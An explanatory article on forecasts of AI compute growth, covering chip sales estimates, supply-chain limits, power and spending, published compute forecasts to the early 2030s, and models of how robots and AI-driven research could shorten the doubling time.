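# Forecasts of how fast AI compute will double in the late 2020s and 2030s, and the role they give to robots

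## What is a compute doubling time, and how fast does AI compute double now?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The world's supply now doubles in well under a year, and some forecasters expect the doubling time to fall to a few months and then to weeks in the late 2020s and 2030s. They expect AI systems to first take over the research that improves chips and software. Robots would then take over the physical work of industry and build chip factories, power plants and more robots, so the supply of human labor would no longer limit growth. The shortest forecast doubling times often refer to the number of robots or to industrial output. Compute may grow at a different rate from either, so interpreting a forecast requires knowing which quantity it covers.

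Developers have consistently improved AI systems' performance by training them with more compute, power and data, according to *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI models and chips. The growth of compute therefore affects how fast AI improves and how much electricity, silicon and money the industry will want. It also matters to a wider debate about economic growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of AI's effect on world output, which range from marginal gains to explosive growth, in which AI speeds up the production of ideas and replaces human labor. The paper traces most of the gap to one assumption, whether AI will come to match people at almost any intellectual task, and warns that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment.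 A compute doubling time of weeks belongs at the explosive end of that range. It would require factories and power stations to multiply on a similar schedule, and whether they can is a question of engineering and money that can be analyzed in parts.

### Units, and how to turn a growth rate into a doubling time

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model, in total FLOP. One is a rate and the other a total, like kilowatts and kilowatt-hours, and people who quote "compute" without a unit may mean either.

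Data centers hold many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts chips by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses numbers eight binary digits long. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

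These are theoretical peak speeds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a chip with better memory can do more useful work at the same peak speed. Useful capacity can therefore grow much faster than peak speed. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6x.

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If it grows by a factor g each year, then

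doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g.

If compute grows 3.3x a year, it doubles in 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3 months, which is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.194, or about 7 months. At 2.5x a year it doubles in about 9 months, and at 2.25x in about 10. These doubling times differ by only about three months, but over five years the first rate multiplies compute by about 390, the second by 98 and the third by 58.

### Four quantities that go by the name of compute

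The *stock* is all the AI compute that exists at a given moment. *Additions* are the compute that chipmakers sell, or that owners install, in a given quarter or year. The two can grow at different rates for years, and writers often quote one rate as if it were the other.

The compute used in the *largest training runs* has grown faster than either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of 5x a year for leading language models since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a similar rate of 4–5x a year for notable models since 2010. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, working together at peak speed, could perform that many operations in about three and a half hours. Because a record run uses only a small part of the world's compute,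 the largest runs can grow faster than the total for a while, as developers link more chips together, train for longer and buy faster chips.

The leading AI laboratories have also taken a growing share of the world's AI compute. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock grew threefold a year. If the two leading laboratories started with 20% of the total and kept outgrowing it at that rate, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's total. Extrapolating the training trend into the 2030s therefore assumes that growth in the total speeds up at some point.

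The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This growth reflects how much companies concentrate their chips at single sites as well as how many chips they have.

*Effective compute* also counts better algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls algorithmic progress. If a new training method halves the number of operations a model needs, effective compute doubles without any new hardware. A forecast in which effective compute doubles in weeks may therefore involve no robots or new factories. Growth in hardware and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply, so if hardware grows 2.5x a year and algorithms become 3x as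 efficient, effective compute grows 7.5x a year and doubles about every four months. Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than hardware growth. Epoch AI found that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level chosen.

### What the sales figures show

Chipmakers do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers using the approach described in its *Methodology*. For Nvidia, it takes the quarterly revenue the company reports for AI computing hardware, uses remarks to investors to help split it among chip models, and divides by estimated prices. For Google's chips, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's shipments outside China had reached 4 million Hopper chips (the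 H100 and its close relatives) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. The corresponding estimates from Epoch's model are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. For most chips, Epoch's 90% interval spans about a factor of two, which matters much more for estimates of how much compute exists than for estimates of its growth over several years.

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the data it had in January 2026 and concluded that global AI computing capacity had been growing 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The widely quoted seven-month doubling time comes from this estimate. However, Epoch fitted the trend to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter, not to total capacity, so 3.3x is strictly the average yearly growth in the capacity added each quarter, over a period that includes an exceptional year.

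Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly sales table gives a separate estimate of the stock. Chipmakers sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to the end of 2023, and the running total reached 6.9 million by the end of 2024 and roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. The total grew more than fourfold in 2024 and about threefold in 2025, so 3.3x a year is a reasonable approximation for the stock as well, though the growth rate was falling. Part of the 2024 increase is an artifact, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in that year and account for about 25% of the compute recorded in its first quarter. Counting only Nvidia and Google, the total grew about 3.6x in 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect of the added companies on its fitted trend minimal.

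More recent growth estimates are lower. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, a doubling time of nine months. It had grown roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth was also slower before the rush. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's chips, is 2.3x a year since 2019. A trend fitted from 2022 onward mixes the surge with the slower growth that followed, so 2.5x is the better guide to the present.

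Additions may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. A lull between chip generations would produce the same pattern, and Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter. In an earlier lull, Epoch AI estimates, computing performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over the market. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, which suggests that growth is picking up again.

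Chips take time to install after they are sold. By You's calculation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. If growth is steady, a constant delay shifts the curve later but doesn't change the doubling time. While the delay is shrinking, the stock of running chips grows faster than sales. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025, but it can't repeat that improvement for long.

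### Why the stock follows the additions

How fast the stock of compute grows each year depends on the size of new additions relative to the existing stock. After a surge, additions are large relative to the older stock, so the total grows quickly even if additions have already slowed. The effect fades as the large additions become part of the existing stock.

An example with round numbers close to Epoch AI's shows this. It assumes that the stock was 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, that chipmakers added 14 million in 2025, and that additions grow 2.5x in every later year. The figures below for 2026 onward are calculated from that assumed growth rate.

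| Year | Additions (millions) | Stock at year-end (millions) | Growth of stock | Doubling time of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 | 21 | 3.0x | 7.6 months |
| 2026 | 35 | 56 | 2.7x | 8.5 months |
| 2027 | 88 | 144 | 2.6x | 8.8 months |
| 2028 | 219 | 362 | 2.5x | 9.0 months |

The doubling time of the stock lengthens by almost a month and a half between the first row and the last, even though nothing about the chip industry changes. If additions grow by a constant factor g each year, the stock settles at g ÷ (g − 1) times the latest year's additions and then also grows by g each year. For g = 2.5, that multiple is 1.67, so 60% of all AI compute would be less than a year old.

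The same arithmetic explains why Epoch AI can leave retired chips out of its count. At 2.5x growth a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the stock, so whether they still work hardly affects the total. If growth slowed a great deal, old chips would make up a larger share, and more of each year's new chips would go to replacing them.

A seven-month doubling time for the stock is accurate for the last few years taken together but probably out of date for late 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 2.6x compute growth over the latest year corresponds to a doubling time of just under nine months. For the stock's doubling time to return to seven months and stay there, growth in additions would have to speed up to 3.3x a year.

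### How an AI chip comes to exist

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for all of these companies except Huawei, which relies on a separate Chinese supply chain because American export controls cut off its access to TSMC. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a production line with several interdependent steps, whose output grows only as fast as the slowest step.

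TSMC's factories, known as fabs, build circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. They print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can make features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and one can weigh 165 tons. The fabs produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced production. Epoch AI estimates that fabs worldwide produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in the twelve months of production that supplied 2025's chips.

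A logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 gigabytes, and its B300, from 2025, carries 288. Memory grew from about half of the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

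TSMC then packages the chip by mounting the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a process called CoWoS. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between memory and logic. Fabs finish the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. A compute doubling time of a few weeks would therefore be shorter than the time one chip takes to go through today's production line. This does not by itself rule out such fast doubling, because a fab can start new wafers before the old ones ship. But manufacturers would have to commit to several doublings' worth of output before the first was delivered.

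The packaged chip then goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the server into a rack, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The racks go into a data center. Companies can build one that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, in about two years.

AI chips also need power. One leading chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a data center uses about twice as much power as its chips because of its servers, networks and cooling. By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had a capacity of some tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 performs about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, an efficiency gain of 1.3x a year. But compute is growing by 2.5x a year, so the electricity needed for each year's new chips almost doubles annually.

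### Three factors that multiply

Every forecast of compute rests, openly or not, on an accounting identity:

growth in compute = growth in chip area produced × growth in performance per area × growth in the share of chips used for AI.

Chip area is the total surface of the advanced wafers that fabs produce. The identity applies to additions to the compute stock, and the stock follows them with the delay described above. In 2025, AI chips took roughly 12% of about 3.3 million advanced wafers, or about 400,000 wafers. Chipmakers sold about 14 million H100-equivalents that year, so each of those 400,000 wafers yielded around 35.

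Spending data provide a check on the measured growth in added compute, because compute added equals dollars spent times performance per dollar. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the measured growth.

Performance per *chip* has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015, but it is not the second factor in the identity, because much of the growth came from using more silicon area per chip. In Epoch AI's table, a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, a large gain for two years. But the B200 has two dies, each about the size of the H100's single die, and TSMC makes both generations with closely related processes. The gain per die is only about 25%, and the rest came from using twice as much silicon. In the recent boom,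 AI compute has grown more from devoting more silicon to AI than from improving the silicon. TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines could handle about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, nearly five times as many.

AI companies could get that silicon partly because they were small customers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most leading-edge wafers, and a chip designer willing to pay more can get some of those wafers without waiting for a new fab. But AI's share can rise only about eightfold from 12% before AI chips use all the world's advanced wafers. Suppose, for illustration, that wafer area grows 1.2x a year, performance per area 1.3x and AI's share 1.6x, so that compute grows 2.5x a year. After about four and a half years the share reaches 100% and can't grow further. Compute growth then falls to 1.56x a year, and the doubling time rises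 from 9 months to 19, even though wafer area and performance per area are growing as fast as before.

Memory and packaging have already reached the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025. Packaging supply eased somewhat during the year as TSMC expanded, but memory supply tightened, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Few other buyers are left to outbid, so getting more memory for AI now requires building more memory factories.

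Performance per area has no single limit of that kind, but one way of raising it is nearly exhausted. Halving the number of binary digits in each calculation roughly doubles a chip's speed, and over the past decade developers went from 32 digits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Denser transistors and better layouts can still help, and Nvidia's Rubin chips will use a finer manufacturing process than its Blackwell chips.

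Chip area is the factor that can keep growing as long as someone builds more fabs, memory plants and EUV machines and finds the electricity to run the chips. It also responds most slowly to extra spending, because each expansion needs construction crews, technicians and suppliers who are short of capacity. Forecasts that give robots a large role in the 2030s are mostly about growth in chip area.

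## What do forecasts to the early 2030s expect without robots?

Several published forecasts project AI compute to 2030 or slightly later, assuming that human workers will keep building the fabs, power plants and data centers. In these forecasts, the stock of compute doubles about every ten months for the next year or so, close to its current pace. After that, doubling takes longer in most of them because spare wafers, electricity or money run short. This slower growth is the baseline for judging any speed-up that robots might bring.

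### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. A supplement to it, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25x a year. This rate multiplies 1.35x annual growth in performance per unit of chip area by 1.65x annual growth in the total area of AI chips produced.

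The first rate comes from Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected the Rubin chip to run six times as fast as an H100 and use 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of area over three years, or roughly 1.35x a year.

Dean based the second rate on packaging and high-bandwidth memory, expecting them to run short before wafers. AI chips took at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and would need no more than about 40% of their capacity by 2027 even if AI chip production doubled every year. Suppliers had expanded packaging and high-bandwidth memory about 2.5-fold in 2024 but were planning for only 1.6x a year afterwards. Dean expected them to double raw capacity each year instead, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. These two adjustments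 nearly cancel out, giving 1.65x a year, almost exactly what the suppliers had announced.

AI itself enters the calculation only through chip design. Dean assumed that leading companies would automate the design of specialized chips in 2027, which raises the performance per area of that year's average chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. This gain is only about 9%, even though the scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Dean expected a small gain because efficiency improvements keep getting harder to find and companies would assign most of their automated researchers to other problems.

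| Year | Produced (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year-end (million) | AI data center spending | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | $270 billion | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | $400 billion | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | $600 billion | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | $1 trillion | 62 GW |

In the forecast, yearly growth in the stock rises slightly, from 2.1x in 2025 to 2.5x in 2027, instead of staying at the headline rate. The forecast for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's sales-based estimate of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

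Beyond 2027, Dean expected limited wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65x a year to around 1.25x. If efficiency still improved 1.35x a year, the compute added each year would then grow about 1.7x annually, doubling every 16 months. The slowdown is more certain than its date. By Dean's inputs (28 H100-sized chips per wafer, and wafer capacity growing 15% a year), the AI chips of 2027 would take only about a fifth of TSMC's advanced wafers, so AI's share could keep rising for a few more years.

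### Two forecasts that run to 2030 and 2031

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates recent growth rates to 2030 wherever it finds no clear obstacle to them. On that basis, the installed capacity of leading AI chips grows 2.3x a year. At that rate, capacity would grow from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to about 1.3 billion by the end of 2030.

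In the same report, the compute used in the largest training runs grows faster, at 4–5x a year, and reaches about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. A leading run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity when Epoch AI wrote the report. After five years of growth at 4x a year, one run would occupy about 40% of the world's chips, and at 5x it would need more chips than the world would have. Growth in the upper half of that range therefore can't last to the end of 2030 unless total capacity grows faster or runs get longer, and Epoch AI expects run lengths to level off.

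Epoch AI says three things could plausibly break the trends: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of research and development. The first two would slow growth, and the third would probably speed it up. The 2.3x figure assumes that none of them happens, so it is more an extrapolation of current trends than an estimate of what is most likely in the physical supply chain.

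Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that AI data center capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Yearly growth falls from 2.2x now to 1.25x at the end, mainly because of limits on the supply of EUV machines. Europe 2031 drew on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that implied 435 GW by 2030, and lowered it in line with the group's newer work. So the AI Futures Project now expects slower growth in compute than it did in April 2025.

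This forecast is of electrical power, so its growth rates are not directly comparable with the others. Power rises from 30 to 370 GW over five years, or 1.65x a year. If computation per watt keeps improving at the recent 1.3x a year, compute grows about 2.15x a year, close to Epoch AI's extrapolation. The two differ by 2031, when power grows only 1.25x a year. With the same efficiency gains, compute then grows 1.6x a year and doubles in about 17 months.

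### Longer lead times

One argument for a slowdown is that larger computing projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in the scale of a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A laboratory can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years. A $10–30 billion project takes two to three years because it needs a very large site and perhaps its own power plant. An investment of around $300 billion would require new leading-edge fabs, which take four to five years.

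Lead times matter because investors don't know what the returns will be, so they prefer to scale up in steps and see what each one earns before deciding on the next. The longer each step takes, the longer they wait for that evidence. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2x a year, and on that trend a laboratory would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With lead times included, Epoch AI put the date at about 2035. Most of that delay comes from assuming that the waits accumulate from one step to the next. Adding just one year for each tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032.

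The essay concedes that the effect could be half as large. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes up to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors may also commit money before they see returns, and cloud companies' spending in 2026 suggests that they have been doing so. The argument is also about a single laboratory, which can still get more compute by raising its share of existing chips. Lead times for power plants and fabs apply to everyone, so the argument is stronger for the world's stock of compute in the 2030s than for any single company's in the 2020s. Epoch AI mentions that robots might shorten construction, but calls this very speculative.

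### What happens when spending stops rising

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, starts from money instead. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov 2025) compares the systems used to train leading models. GPT-4 trained in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The site that OpenAI was building in Abilene, Texas, was to hold 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system, which works out to growth of 3.55x a year.

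Most of the growth came from larger budgets. The cost of a leading training system rose 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026, to $22–28 billion, while computing power per dollar improved only about 1.4x a year. If the cost kept rising at the same rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets level off, computing power would grow only about 1.4x a year. Its doubling time would rise from under 7 months to about 25 months, and repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

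Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, replied that even 1.4x may be too high. Much of the improvement in chips comes from packing transistors more densely, by about 1.25x a year, and the industry has kept up that rate by spending more and more on semiconductor research. Sales of AI chips will soon fund most of this research. If spending on AI chips stops growing, the research budget will too, and gains in density could shrink towards zero. Todd acknowledged that sales of phones and other devices might keep the research going.

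A supply-side calculation in the discussion under Nesov's post gives slightly faster growth. It multiplies 1.3x annual growth in chip production by 1.2x annual growth in performance per area to get 1.56x a year, or a doubling time of 19 months. Profit margins explain part of the difference. Nvidia's prices are far above its costs, and a slump in demand would force those prices down, so the same money would buy more chips. That gain can happen only once, and Nesov reckoned that removing all avoidable margins would save less than three of the 22 years.

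The argument concerns the largest single training system, but the same arithmetic applies to the compute that the whole industry adds each year. Budgets level off only if AI fails to earn enough to justify larger ones. This condition is the weak point of Nesov's argument, because a forecaster who expects AI to automate much of the economy will reject it. In 2026, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov still expected growth to slow. He expected tenfold increases in the largest practical model size in 2026, 2028 and 2032, so the interval doubles from two years to four.

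### The effect on AI capabilities

A slowdown in compute growth would matter less if software could make up for it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a case in which it can't. The paper uses the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that the agent completes half of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

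Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C).

In the second, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute E that researchers spend on experiments, and on how much harder new ideas become to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

After a short adjustment, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, the growth rates of both terms are fixed multiples of compute's growth rate. The time horizon's growth rate is too, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon also takes twice as long.

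Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within them, though the increase flattened somewhat among the largest models. They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, agents that can complete month-long tasks half of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that can do so 80% of the time are delayed by seven years.

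These delays depend on leaving researchers out of the second equation. Including human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But including millions of AI researchers could make a large difference if they can find better algorithms with few experiments. The authors say their assumption rules out such a takeoff in software. The model therefore shows how much a compute slowdown would delay progress if experiments are the bottleneck, which is still disputed.

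### The money in late 2026

So far, budgets have not leveled off. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also reports strong demand, based on the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

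The same guidance also points to slower growth. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about as much as they spent in the third. If they kept spending at that rate through 2027, they would spend around $860 billion that year, about 18% more than in 2026. If performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, as it has since 2023, the amount of compute they add would grow about 1.75x in 2027, well below the recent 2.5x. To maintain 2.5x growth, they would have to spend about $1.2 trillion in 2027, $2.1 trillion in 2028 and almost $3.5 trillion in 2029, which is more than a tenth of US GDP.

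Contracts make a collapse in 2027 unlikely. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. Alphabet's part alone exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. But the total also covers energy and leases, and the companies will spend it over several years. Spending on the 2.5x path would exceed $3 trillion in 2027 and 2028 alone. The commitments support a minimum level of additions for the next year or two, but they fall well short of financing the present growth rate to 2029.

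Shareholders have become warier. Technology shares were falling before the October results, and EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reported the Nasdaq's steepest one-day drop since June. Lower share prices make new fabs, memory lines and data centers more expensive to finance, though they don't cancel chips already ordered. The new facilities take two years or more to build, so any reduction in added compute would appear from late 2028 onwards.

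### Power and grid connections

Spending more doesn't always add capacity sooner. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, as Fitzgerald noted. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025), connecting a large new source of electricity to the American grid takes over five years, far longer than building the data center. A power plant that joined the connection queue in late 2026 would therefore contribute nothing to the capacity added from 2027 to 2029.

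If compute grows 2.5x a year and efficiency improves 1.3x a year, AI's power needs would rise from Europe 2031's 30 GW to about 110 GW at the start of 2028 and 410 GW at the start of 2030, nearly a third of US generating capacity today. Bain, a consultancy, expected a total of 200 GW by 2030 in its *Technology Report*. Dean estimated that only 15 GW was in use at the end of 2025, half of Europe 2031's figure for about the same date, although their chip estimates nearly agree. Either the chips and their buildings draw more power than Dean assumed, or operators have built more capacity than their chips use so far. If the chips and buildings do draw more, the 62 GW in the 2027 forecast is too low.

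One way for data centers to avoid the queue is to agree to reduce their demand at times. A Duke University study cited by Patel and Dean found that the American grid could take another 76 GW of data centers if they did this for about 22 hours a year. In an optimistic scenario for AI, that covers growth only until about 2028. After that, either the grid must expand or companies must generate their own electricity on site, as some already do with gas turbines. The three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 GW to all customers over five years, so at planned production rates gas can't supply enough power for the 2.5x path.

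Patel and Dean think higher prices would raise production rates. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data center, and an idle chip is far more expensive than the electricity it would have used. If AI companies paid twice the going price for 100 GW of turbines, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of their manufacturers' capital spending. But the turbine makers nearly went bankrupt after expanding for a boom in the early 2000s that never came, and a new factory pays off only if demand lasts for decades. Solar panels are cheap and plentiful, though a 1 GW data center needs 4–7 GW of them, with batteries, to run through the night and the winter.

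Patel and Dean suspect labor may be the worst shortage. The 1.2 GW site in Abilene employed over 5,000 people, and at that ratio 100 GW would take about 417,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so higher pay could attract enough of them for a few years. On the 2.5x path, however, the industry would need to build around 200 GW in 2029, and training a workforce takes longer than building a data center.

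### The forecasts as doubling times

The table converts each forecast into a doubling time, using the average growth rate where a source gives only start and end figures. Forecasts without robots imply that AI compute will double about every one and a half to two years in the early 2030s, much slower than today's nine months. This is the baseline against which to compare forecasts with robots.

| Forecast | What doubles | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
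|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | World stock, H100-equivalents | March 2025 to end of 2027 | 2.25x | 10 months |
| Dean, with efficiency still rising 1.35x | Yearly additions | After 2027 | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Epoch AI | Installed chip capacity | To 2030 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Largest training run | To 2030 | 4–5x | 5–6 months |
| Europe 2031 | Data center capacity, GW | 2026 to 2031 | 1.65x | 17 months |
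| Europe 2031 | Data center capacity, GW | Final year | 1.25x | 37 months |
| Epoch AI, with lead times | Value of one laboratory's compute | 2025 to 2035 | 1.5x | 20 months |
| Nesov | Largest training system | After spending levels off | 1.4x | 25 months |

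## Why would automation shorten the doubling time?

In the forecasts without robots, many of the shortages that slow compute growth result from a lack of workers. A company that wants twice as many fabs needs about twice as many technicians, and its suppliers need more people to build lithography machines and substations, but the workforce hardly grows from one year to the next. Compute could grow faster if machines did this work, and growth could keep accelerating if machines also did the research that improves them.

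### Machines that make machines

Let K be the quantity of productive machines in an economy. In a typical growth model, doubling K with the same number of workers raises output by only about a quarter, because there are too few people to make full use of the new machines. Investment in machines therefore can't sustain growth alone. But robots that do the workers' jobs are machines too. Doubling K then doubles the labor force as well, and output doubles, provided that land, energy and raw materials keep up. If the economy reinvests a constant share of its output,

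K′ = aK,

where K′ is the yearly increase in machines, after replacing worn-out ones, and a is the increase per existing machine. K then grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 ÷ a years. With a = 0.9, the stock doubles in about nine months, whether it consists of a thousand machines or a billion.

Replacing workers with robots therefore raises the growth rate once. The doubling time keeps shrinking only if a keeps rising. It might rise because a larger industry learns from experience, or because AI running on the new chips finds better designs for robots, chips and fabs. The simplest way to write this is to let productivity rise with a small power of K:

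K′ = aK^(1+ε).

Each doubling then takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If ε is 0.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. After about five years the stock has doubled seven times, instead of the five it would at a constant rate, and the latest doubling has taken five months. Under this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, so the equation must fail before then, when energy, materials or possible improvements run out. If ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last.

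### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. The paper gives explicitly rough estimates of how likely each loop is to accelerate once AI has taken over the work. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict.

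| Loop | Work that machines take over | What improves | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI laboratories | Use of all chips, old and new | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Performance of new chips | Many months to refit fabs and make the chips in volume | 65% |
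| Chip production | Building and running fabs, including mining and transport | Number of chips | Years to build fabs | 80% |

The software loop raises effective compute without adding physical compute. The chip technology loop adds physical compute, mainly by raising performance per unit of chip area, though better processes may also get more chips out of the same fab. The chip production loop increases the total chip area produced, and it is the only loop that needs robots.

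Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI laboratories can record their own work to train on. Semiconductor research depends on specialized knowledge that experienced engineers pass on to apprentices, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production involves the widest range of tasks, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other areas of AI.

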